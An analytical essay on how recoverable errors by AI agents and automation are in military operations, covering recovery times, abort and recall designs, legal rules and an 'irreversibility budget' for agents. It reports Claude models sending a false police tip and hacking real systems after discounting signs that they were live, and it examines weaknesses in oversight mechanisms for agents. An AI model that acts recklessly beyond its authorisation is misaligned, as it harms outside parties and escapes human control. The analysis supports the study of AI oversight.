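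A language-model agent sent a more recent false message, though in a civilian setting. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a Business Times report from the same month describe the aftermath. Police systems or staff had marked the tip as spam, and the force called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among several in which Claude acted on real websites during tests or internal work. The company judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

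The Philadelphia tip went uncorrected for about two months and did almost no harm, while the Hawaii alert frightened a whole state in 38 minutes. In the loss model, the difference is in the harm per hour, which depended on whether recipients believed the message. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, so nobody there limited the damage. If a detective had believed it, two months would have been long enough to question witnesses or drop a better lead, and an apology would not have restored the officers' time or the witnesses' memories. Military intelligence staff may be less suspicious of an agent's report than police are of anonymous tips, because the report arrives through an official channel in the expected format, as the false report about the Chinese ship did.

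### Exposed operations

American agencies use the term "spillage" for classified information ending up on a computer system not authorised to hold it. The federal security catalogue *NIST SP 800-53* sets out the standard response, which deals with copies of the information. Staff identify what spilled and alert colleagues through a channel the spill has not touched. They isolate the contaminated system, erase the information and look for other systems it may have reached. An AI agent adds places to search, because information that passes through it may also be in its conversation logs, its stored memory and the records of the company that runs the model.

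If only cleared staff opened the file, this procedure comes close to restoring secrecy, because they can delete their copies and have a legal duty to keep silent. It is less reliable when investigators can't tell who opened the file. A log can show that an outsider downloaded a document, but a missing entry does not prove that nobody did. The owner of an exposed secret therefore often can't tell whether the exposure is still reversible. A careful commander has to treat a possible exposure as a real one and change the plan, even if no opponent ever saw the document.

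Once a secret reaches the wrong person, that person's actions can matter more than the sender's. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed coming air strikes in Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal. One of them had accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, and the defence secretary posted launch times there before the aircraft struck. Goldberg kept the details to himself until the strikes were over, and the operation went ahead. People made this error, but an agent that filled in a recipient list could have made the same one. If the extra reader had been working for the other side, deleting the messages would not have protected the pilots.

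Removing an intruder from a network can take much longer than removing a document. In 2008 the malicious program agent.btz, which despite its name had nothing to do with AI agents, infected American military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2010 that it entered through a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. The program copied itself to other removable drives, so another drive could reinfect a cleaned machine. Wired reported that the clean-up took the Pentagon nearly 14 months. The database recoveries at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club took between one and three days.

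Restoring the machines did not show what data, if any, had left them. Lynn called the agent.btz infection the most significant breach of American military computers up to that time and attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency. In the same Wired report, some of the people who worked on the clean-up doubted that it was a deliberate attack on the Pentagon, and the government has not published proof that the program carried secrets out. The practical effects are clearer. The department banned flash drives for more than a year, and units that used them to move maps and images had to find other ways. Concern about agent.btz also contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command.

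Exposure also destroys the value of tools that work only while the other side does not know about them. Such tools often rely on a software flaw that the maker has not yet found. In the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 of these flaws and the programs that use them. They estimated that such a flaw and its program last 6.9 years on average before the flaw becomes public, and that outsiders independently find about 5.7 per cent of a given stock each year. Their data came largely from one private group, so the figures may not fit a government's collection, but they give a sense of scale. If an agent carelessly used such a tool where a defender could capture a copy, the owner might lose within hours a capability it could have expected to keep for years.

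Other people can also use a tool once it is exposed. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that American press reports traced to the National Security Agency. According to the Washington Post, the agency had warned Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the tools were published. The warning limited the damage, but it also meant that the affected tools no longer worked on patched computers. Many owners had still not installed the patch in May, when attackers used one of the tools to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals among many other victims. The agency could write new tools, but it could not take back the published ones.

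Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, disclosed between July and September, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

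The company could disconnect the models and tell the owners, but it could not undo the intrusions. In a military exercise, the same configuration error might lead an agent into a foreign government's network. The foreign defenders could then learn how the agent works, and they would have to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or the start of an attack. Disconnecting the agent would not erase what they had learned or show them whether the intrusion was deliberate.

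### Errors that armed forces can undo

Cases of this kind can give a false picture of military work. Most publicly known military agents do paperwork, and a defender of their use could fairly argue that paperwork errors are as recoverable there as in any office. Each error below has an ordinary remedy, but the consequences can be worse if people act on the error before correcting it.

| Error | What undoes it | When it stops being recoverable |
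|---|---|---|
| An agent puts the wrong bridge in a draft plan | An officer returns to the earlier version | A commander issues orders from the draft and a unit carries them out |
| An agent sends spare parts to the wrong base | Drivers take them to the right one, at the cost of fuel and days | The waiting unit needs the parts before they arrive |
| An agent corrupts a planning database | Administrators rebuild it from a clean copy and re-enter later work | Planners have already used the false entries and nobody knows which plans contain them |

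The objection holds for the number of errors but not necessarily for the total harm. In the opening section's invented figures, a restored database error causes a loss of 320 units and a wrong strike a loss of 10,300. If 99 of every 100 military errors cause the same loss as the database error and one ends in a wrong strike, the average loss is 0.99 × 320 + 0.01 × 10,300, or about 420 units, and the strike accounts for about a quarter of it. If more than three errors in a hundred led to wrong strikes, the strikes would account for most of the loss. Nobody has published the real proportion, and it may be close to zero for agents with no role in targeting.

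The proportion of errors that become irreversible also depends on whether people correct them in time. Before the missile strike on Minab, the error was an outdated database entry that an analyst could have corrected.

A fix can also arrive too late. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery did not use AI, but its clock became less accurate the longer its software ran. According to the General Accounting Office's 1992 report, the clock was off by a third of a second after about 100 hours. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. Restarting the computer, which took a minute or two, would have cleared the error. *Machine Failing* recounts that specialists knew about the fault and had already written a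 repair, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the system running for so long. The repaired software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

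## Recovery time when an opponent is acting

The repaired Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after the Scud struck. PocketOS took about three days to recover its data, and nobody tried to exploit the delay. If a military unit lost its data for that long, an opponent might. Three civilian failures help show how recovery time is spent after an error and who can reverse its effects. They involved ordinary automation, not AI agents, so they are analogies, but the companies and their regulators published detailed timings.

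### Stopping the cause is quicker than repairing the effects

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes software that monitors computers for intruders, and it sends that software new configuration files several times a day. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Windows computers crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024), computers could download the faulty file for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike reveals what went wrong* reports that about 8.5 million machines were affected.

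Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it. Many of the others crashed at every restart before they could fetch the correction, so a technician had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike states in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by the afternoon of 29 July, and that the number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. Recovery therefore took up to eleven days, or about 200 times as long as the fault was live, though the company may have reached 99 per cent some days before it reported the figure. But the percentage includes computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline could have been higher than 1 per cent.

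The damage at PocketOS was in one place, so one restoration repaired it, but CrowdStrike's error was on millions of machines, and each needed its own repair. If an agent sent a faulty setting to every radio in a brigade, its operators could stop the agent within minutes, but technicians might still have to visit each vehicle, some of them under fire.

### Who can cancel a trade

Stock exchanges can cancel completed transactions, which few other institutions can do. *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010) reports that during that day's "flash crash" the Dow Jones index of thirty large American companies fell 573 points in five minutes, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. Schapiro then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. At least one share that opened above $40 sold for a cent, because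 automated systems matched orders to placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price before that period. Five days later, Schapiro counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the regulators' later report, reports more than 20,000 cancelled orders in over 300 securities. Many other trades stood despite badly depressed prices. If a share had last traded at $40 before 2:40, an investor who sold it at $16 got it back, while one who sold at $17 did not. Any cut-off produces such cases, and a lower cut-off would have taken shares away from more buyers who had done nothing wrong and might already have resold them.

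Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of American share trading, got much less relief two years later. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong on 1 August 2012.

1. A technician installed new order-routing software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth.
2. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that activated it.
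3. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that told the old code when it had filled a customer's order. Without it, the old code kept sending orders.
4. From 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It closed these positions with new trades, which is compensation rather than restoration. The day after the error, Knight Capital Group (2012) put the loss at about $440 million. The SEC later put it at more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the error.

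Knight wanted the exchanges to cancel many of the trades, but the SEC held to the rules it had adopted after the flash crash, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only beyond set prices (listed in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange*). Few trades qualified because, under the SEC's order approving the rules (Federal Register, 2010), exchanges would cancel only trades at least 30 per cent away from a reference price when an event affected twenty or more stocks. The rules fixed such thresholds in advance because traders had found it unclear how the exchanges chose the 60 per cent cut-off for the flash crash. An exception for system malfunctions covered the exchanges' own systems but not their users'.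 Knight's orders helped to move 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent, but presumably few of them by 30. In a letter to the SEC in July 2010, Knight had argued for judging erroneous trades by principles instead of numerical thresholds.

| | How long the error ran | What people undid | Who had the power to undo it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | Nearly all the crashes, within eleven days | The owner of each computer | Days of lost work |
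| Flash crash, 2010 | About 20 minutes | Trades at least 60 per cent off the earlier price | The exchanges, acting together | Losses on less extreme trades |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Extreme trades in six stocks | The exchange, within fixed limits | A loss of over $460 million |

An exchange can reverse both sides of a trade because buyer and seller accepted its rules before trading. A commander has similar power within a single force. If an agent orders the wrong depot to send fuel, the commander can cancel the order and the depot will comply. An ally may agree to help undo an error. An opponent has no reason to return a position it captured while an agent's error left that position undefended, and, as Scharre observed, war has no arbiter to force its return.

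The side that made the error may be the only one able to stop it. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, accept an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. A commander may still order a pause, but must weigh it against the advantage it would give the opponent.

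### What an opponent can do with the hours

In war, the harm per hour in the loss formula can jump, because an opponent can make one hour of an outage far more harmful than the rest. Suppose an agent's error leaves an air-defence unit without its tracking data for *T* hours. If attacks come at random, at an average of *a* per hour, the chance of at least one during the outage is 1 − e^(−*aT*). The attack rates below are invented. The durations are those of the CrowdStrike fault and the Amazon outage, the 30 hours widely reported for PocketOS, and the three days PocketOS needed to recover its data.

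| Length of outage | One attack a month | One attack a day | One attack every four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 minutes | 0.2% | 5% | 28% |
| 13 hours | 2% | 42% | 96% |
| 30 hours | 4% | 71% | over 99% |
| 3 days | 10% | 95% | over 99% |

In a quiet sector, the unit could probably accept a recovery time like Amazon's. Under daily attack, it would have a 42 per cent chance of facing an attack without its data. The model probably understates the danger, because real attacks are not random. An opponent who notices the outage can attack during it, and one who caused it can have the attack ready. Attacks can also continue long after the opening days of a war. O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking the American military presence in the region nearly nine months into the war.

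### Errors at forty-two strikes an hour

An error in a targeting system can also keep doing harm while nobody knows about it. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons can't both describe total output, and the one from CSIS may be closer to describing what a given number of planners can do. Both sources agree on the 1,000 strikes, or about 42 an hour.

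People approved these strikes, so the following calculation is only an analogy for a targeting agent. Suppose a fault makes 2 per cent of strikes wrong and goes undiscovered for 13 hours. Both numbers are invented.

wrong strikes before discovery = strikes per hour × share that are wrong × hours to discovery

42 × 0.02 × 13 ≈ 11

About 540 strikes would take place in those 13 hours, and about 11 would hit the wrong place. The next table varies both assumptions and keeps the opening day's pace.

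| Share of strikes that are wrong | Discovery after 1 hour | After 13 hours | After 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 10.8 | 25 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 27.1 | 62.5 |

Halving either the error share or the time to discovery halves the formula's result, but the error share matters more in practice. Earlier discovery helps only if the wrong strikes have a common cause that people can then remove. If each wrong strike came from a different outdated record, finding errors sooner would still leave 20 wrong strikes out of 1,000, while a lower error share would prevent some of them.

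Errors could plausibly share a common cause, though, and the time to discovery could then matter as much as the error share or more. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that because software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems. He also said operators have very little time to review each target. Time to discovery can also vary much more than the error share, from minutes to months.

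The Minab strike shows how slow recovery can be. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard check on what a strike hit, and these indicated that the US was responsible, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Commanders then put off ordering the third stage for months. That stage is a review of the intelligence, which would help explain what had happened. Finding out why a strike went wrong takes much longer than finding out that it did, and people usually need to know why before they can prevent another.

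Knight Capital's staff had the same difficulty. Before trading opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the old code, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account and could not tell where they came from. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too. A targeting staff that misread the source of an error could make a similar mistake, such as switching from a corrected list back to an outdated one.

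Stopping everything is safer, but at the opening day's pace, a six-hour pause would hold back 250 strikes to prevent five wrong ones. A commander who believed those strikes protected friendly troops would be tempted to continue, especially before anyone had shown that the errors had a common cause. The opponent could also use the pause to attack, whereas an online shop that takes its website down for six hours loses sales but faces no such threat from its competitors.

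The figures probably overstate the danger in some respects. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 14 an hour. At that pace, 13 hours would allow fewer than four wrong strikes. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets long before, so they had more time to check them than the rate of 42 strikes an hour suggests. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. The real share of wrong strikes is also unknown. If Minab had been the only one among the first 1,000, the share would be 0.1 per cent, and a 13-hour delay would allow about one wrong strike in every two such episodes.

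### Fighting without the system

Armed forces expect their equipment to fail. American units plan their communications in four layers (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) so they can still pass orders if a radio network fails. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly in case satellite navigation failed. An army that has practised with paper maps may be better prepared for an outage than a company with only one booking system. Much military work can also wait. A personnel office can process a transfer two days late, and an after-action report can usually wait a week.

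The war in Ukraine provides some evidence for this view. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a Viasat satellite network, including several thousand in Ukraine. Viasat sent out nearly 30,000 replacements because some modems, like the computers that CrowdStrike's file had crashed, could not be repaired remotely. A Ukrainian cybersecurity official, Victor Zhora, at first described a huge loss of communications. He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the armed forces had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite link as a backup, so the effect on them was limited. This was a deliberate attack, not an agent's error, and Ukraine had a reason to play down the damage. If Zhora's later account is right, recovery could take weeks without much military harm because the units had another way to communicate.

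Fallbacks work less well when a system has replaced the people who used to do the job. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If Maven failed and their output per person fell back to the 2003 level, they would do about a hundredth of the work. Cooper, quoted by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, said that AI tools can do in seconds tasks that took hours or days, so without them those tasks would take hours or days again.

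A slower pace may be acceptable for strikes that can wait, and may even give people time to check, but it is much more dangerous for an air-defence crew with a missile approaching.

The Pentagon also lacked a ready substitute for the language model inside Maven. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the Pentagon had depended on one vendor, Anthropic, and could not easily have switched to other models, because integrating each one into classified systems takes a lot of work. He promised this would not happen again. Palantir says its software works with many models.

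Practice with degraded systems prepares people better for equipment that stops working than for equipment that gives wrong answers. A crew facing a blank screen knows to pick up the radio, but a believable false position gives them no reason to. Agents often make errors of this second kind, such as the false report about the Chinese ship. Practising recovery also carries risks. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with invented market data, and on the Monday one of its trading desks kept using that data to quote real prices, a mistake that cost nearly $7.5 million.

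Public figures on military recovery times come mainly from intrusions. In 2015 the Pentagon took the Joint Staff's unclassified email system offline for nearly two weeks after hackers got in, which affected about 4,000 people. Removing the agent.btz worm took nearly 14 months. These figures come from clearing intruders out of networks, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a unit could correct an agent's mistake. They include no recovery time for an error by a military AI agent. Army Cyber Command's commander says that none of its agents has strayed, so it would have none to report. An exercise could provide one if the organisers planted a false entry in an agent's output, let an opposing team exploit it, and timed how long the staff took to notice it and correct every plan that had used it.

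## Ways to make military actions recoverable, and their limits

An opponent can exploit the hours that recovery takes, so a military unit gains more from stopping an error before it takes effect than from repairing it quickly afterwards. Those who see recoverability as a design choice can point to several existing methods. Staff can hold an order before anyone carries it out, crews can turn some weapons away in flight, and commanders can choose a temporary effect, such as jamming, over a permanent one. Engineers developed these methods for weapons under human control, so they are analogies for AI agents, but an agent with access to the same weapons would face the same limits.

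### Before the point of no return

A holding period, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, postpones the point of no return without changing the action itself. Applied to military strikes, it would delay each one but would not reduce the number per hour, as long as enough people were there to check them. If staff had held every strike for ten minutes on the opening day of the Iran war, when American forces struck about 42 targets an hour, about seven strikes would have been waiting at any moment (42 × 10/60). Giving each strike one reviewer for the full ten minutes would have taken 21 people over three eight-hour shifts. Half-hour checks would have taken 63.

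A ten-minute delay makes little difference to a strike on a building, but a truck-mounted missile launcher may have driven away by then, and an air-defence crew may not have ten minutes. The extra time also helps only if reviewers look at different evidence; at Minab, another half-hour with the same outdated database would have revealed nothing new.

Messages are easier to hold back. After the false missile alert of 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency began requiring a second person to confirm an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance. A second person who knew about the drill might have stopped the officer who sent the alert.

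Operators can redirect some weapons or call off their attacks after launch. The American Switchblade, a small drone that explodes on impact, has a "wave-off" function that lets the operator break off an attack and choose another target. A crew guiding a bomb by laser can move the beam towards empty ground. Recent versions of the Tomahawk, the type of missile that hit the school at Minab, can receive new coordinates by satellite. A Tomahawk flies at about 880 kilometres an hour, so a 1,000-kilometre flight takes around 68 minutes. If an analyst noticed a mistake 40 minutes after launch, the staff would have 28 minutes to confirm it, find someone with authority and send the signal.

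The time available to steer a weapon away can also be much shorter than its flight. On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft launched a bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A crew member was steering it by a television picture when a passenger train came onto the bridge. At least ten people died. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded in 2000 that the person steering had probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The crew, who now knew about the train, then launched a second steerable bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train as well. The committee could not agree on whether the second launch was reckless.

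### What the law and American policy require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection. They must also do so if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross lists a similar duty as binding on all states.

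The duty begins only when an error "becomes apparent", so the law does not help the victims of an error that nobody has noticed. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it added that the duty applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. An officer who approves a strike and moves on to the next one has the authority but may never see the new information. An AI agent that compares new images with the target file might detect the change but have no authority to act on it.

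One option is to let a military AI agent suspend strikes but never start them. A wrong suspension usually causes only a delay, because the crew can attack later, but soldiers waiting for support under fire could die in the meantime. Opponents would also learn to trigger suspensions, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition store.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version had a weapon "seek" further input, which arguably let it continue if nobody replied. But that version also required measures that would "ensure" this behaviour,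 a higher standard of proof than sufficient confidence.

The rule applies when a weapon cannot stay within its limits. A missile that flies on schedule to the coordinates its commander approved could satisfy the rule even if a school stands there. A broader principle in the directive requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways, but somebody has to notice the behaviour first.

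Most military agents fall outside the directive. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it would not require an agent that broke into the wrong network to stop or ask. On the usual reading, it also would not require this of an agent that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring the rule closer to the point where the Minab error arose.

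The text may also be about to change. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still quoted the stop-or-ask rule in March. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks a rapid update posed to American troops, allies and partners, and asked how the department would limit them if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still described the directive's reviews before development and before fielding, so the 2023 wording appears to have outlasted the deadline.

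Wood and Hamilton also identify a problem for any abort function, which is that testing a retrained model can take longer than developing the next version. Armed forces have good reason to retrain on new battlefield data, but even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. An agent that reliably obeyed abort orders might therefore become less reliable after an update. Engineers can reduce this risk by putting the abort function in separate hardware or fixed code that retraining does not change. Wood and Hamilton recommend placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development instead of starting when a system is nearly ready.

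Other outside limits look weak. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after it refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Binding international rules do not seem close either. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported in November that both countries looked set to resist a push in Geneva to begin negotiations.

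### Recall after launch

Nuclear planners had to think about recall early, because a mistaken launch could be catastrophic and irreversible. During the Cold War the US Air Force could launch nuclear-armed bombers on a warning alone. Under a procedure called fail-safe, later renamed positive control, crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of a Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews started their engines, and commanders stood them down after checking the warning sensors directly.

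A ballistic missile has no crew to turn it around, and one fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour. Test missiles carry explosive charges so that safety officers can destroy them if they stray. As far as the public record shows, the United States does not fit such charges to the missiles it keeps ready for war.

The physicist Sherman Frankel proposed a way to destroy nuclear missiles in flight in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-Armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, a 1990 article in the journal Science & Global Security. If someone launched a missile by accident or without authority, its owner would send a coded signal that made it self-destruct. This would provide a form of recall for the weapon for which recall matters most, and test ranges already used the basic technology.

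The main objection is that an enemy could send the signal too. A country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack would not want to give its opponent a way to destroy them all in flight. Codes can reduce this risk. Suppose each missile accepts only one 64-bit code. An enemy sending a million guesses a second throughout a 30-minute flight would have roughly one chance in ten billion of finding it. But codes do not protect against a spy who copies the list or a flaw in the receiver that affects every missile. Enough people must have access to the codes for the owner to find and send the right one within minutes, though each extra person makes a theft more likely.

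Frankel's device would also have to work quickly. A charge on the missile is useful only until the warheads separate, within minutes of launch. After that, each warhead would need its own receiver. Meanwhile, the target country would see the missile on its radar and might retaliate before it learned that the owner meant to destroy it. Leaders who trusted the device might also be more willing to launch on an uncertain warning. Frankel proposed it only for accidental and unauthorised launches, but a commander could also use it after a deliberate one.

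There may be only minutes to stop a missile launched by mistake. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan about seven minutes later without killing anyone. India acknowledged the launch after two days. Pakistan publicly asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had failed. To use one, someone in India would have had to notice the launch, work out where the missile was going and get permission to destroy it within those seven minutes.

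Bombers and Frankel's missiles differ in what happens when no signal arrives, and an enemy can exploit either design.

| Design | If the enemy jams the signal | If the enemy forges the signal |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon continues unless it receives an abort order, as in Frankel's proposal | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack | The enemy can stop a justified attack |
| The weapon turns back unless it receives an order to continue, as with bombers | A justified attack fails | The enemy can make a weapon go on that should have turned back, though it has little reason to |

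The second design is safer for bystanders but makes the user less likely to succeed, particularly against an opponent who jams well. An armed agent operating near Russian or Ukrainian jammers might lose its link many times a day, and its commander would be under pressure to let it continue without it.

### Effects that end when the operator stops

A commander can also choose an action with a temporary effect. The US Air Force's 2004 doctrine on counterspace operations, meaning action against an opponent's use of space, distinguished five effects: deception, disruption, denial, degradation and destruction. Disruption and denial are temporary, while degradation and destruction are permanent. The US Space Force's Counter Communications System, a ground-based jammer, blocks satellite links with radio signals. The satellite works again when the operators switch the jammer off.

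Destroying a satellite affects everyone who uses the same orbits. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a test and created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. After a similar Russian test in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their spacecraft. Nobody can collect the pieces, so an agent that chose the wrong satellite to destroy would cause harm for decades. If the same agent jammed the wrong satellite, its operators could stop the jamming within seconds of noticing.

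But ending the jamming does not undo what happened during it. A ship may have sent a distress call that nobody received. If the satellite carried missile warnings, the country that relied on it could not know that the jamming was temporary. It might take the silence for the start of an attack and respond in a way that cannot be undone.

Cyber operations offer more ways to restore the earlier state, because the attacker can keep a copy of whatever it changes. In *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (2010), Neil Rowe of the US Naval Postgraduate School described four techniques:

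- encrypting the victim's data and decrypting it after the fighting;
- scrambling the victim's systems in a way that the attacker can reverse;
- withholding important data while keeping a copy to return later;
- deceiving the victim into believing that damage has occurred, then revealing the truth.

Rowe saw legal and practical advantages in reversible cyberattacks, including lower reparations after a war. The attacker has to prepare the reversal before the attack, just as a database owner has to make a backup before an error. The NotPetya worm of 2017 displayed an offer to decrypt victims' files for a payment, but the attackers had prepared no working way to do so.

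Even a careful attacker depends on the victim to undo the damage. If the defenders find the intrusion and cut off the attacker's access, they may also prevent the repair, and they have little reason to run a decryption program that an enemy sends them.

*Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) sets out the principles of Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations for the country's intelligence and defence bodies. The force commits to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. Precision and calibration limit how far an effect spreads and how strong it is, which reduces the harm from an error but does not make the error reversible. The publication also describes a "doctrine of cognitive effect", which aims to change how opponents think and behave, for instance by making them lose confidence in their own information. Sometimes the opponent is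 not meant to realise that a cyber operation caused the problem.

This aim conflicts with reversal. Suppose an agent carried out such an operation against the wrong organisation and made its staff distrust their own network. The operators could restore every file, but the distrust would remain until someone explained what had happened. Explaining would reveal that the operators had access, and probably how they got it, and that disclosure could not be undone.

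### An allowance for irreversible actions

The methods so far apply to one action at a time. Sahoo also proposes a limit on the total, called an irreversibility budget. Each tool call *a* receives a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1. A read-only database query scores 0 and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The scores add up as the mission goes on:

I_C(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(a_t)

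The commander sets a limit, I_B. When the running total, I_C(t), reaches I_B, the agent must pause and ask a person for new authorisation. This partly answers Oktenli's objection to checking steps one at a time, because small steps also count towards the total. Agents must also show the operator their planned steps and how much of the limit these would use.

In Sahoo's example of eight surveillance drones, each has a budget of 5.0. The share of the budget remaining, 1 − I_C/I_B, is one of the six measures behind the control score. The next table applies the same numbers to a hypothetical armed agent whose strikes each score 1, and assumes the other five measures stay higher than this one.

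| Strikes so far | Budget used | Share left | Response level | Can the agent strike again without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Normal | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | Elevated monitoring, at its lower edge | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | Restricted to reversible actions | No |

The agent could make three strikes before the rules held it to reversible actions, though in practice the limit might be two. The drones in Sahoo's scenario start with 2 per cent of their budgets, or 0.1 units, already used, so a second strike would leave 0.58 of the budget, which is inside the restricted level.

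The eight drones share a collective budget of 25. If each had its own control score and made three strikes, the group would make 24 and stay within that budget. In the scenario, one drone's low score restricts all eight, which would lower the total. The group could still make 17 strikes if they were evenly spread, because every drone could make two before any drone's third triggered the restriction.

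A smaller budget would not solve the problem, because under the formula the agent adds an action's score only after taking the action, then pauses if the total has reached the limit. Even with a budget of 1 or 0.5, the first strike goes ahead before the pause. Showing planned steps in advance gives an operator a chance to intervene, but the formula does not make the agent wait for a reply.

The scale also caps each action at 1, so a strike on an empty hut and a strike on a crowded school can use the same amount, and small steps can together use more than either. By minute 28 of the scenario, a drone has used 1.45 units by observing, moving and sending assessments, and the share left has fallen to 0.71. By this measure, those steps are more irreversible in total than a single strike that kills someone.

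There is another problem at the end of the scenario. The overall score at minute 45 is 0.86, so the share of the budget left must be at least that high. But spent units never come back under the formula, so the share could not have risen from 0.71 unless somebody had enlarged or renewed the budget. Sahoo does allow commanders to replenish it, but this restores the agent's permission to act without undoing anything it has already done.

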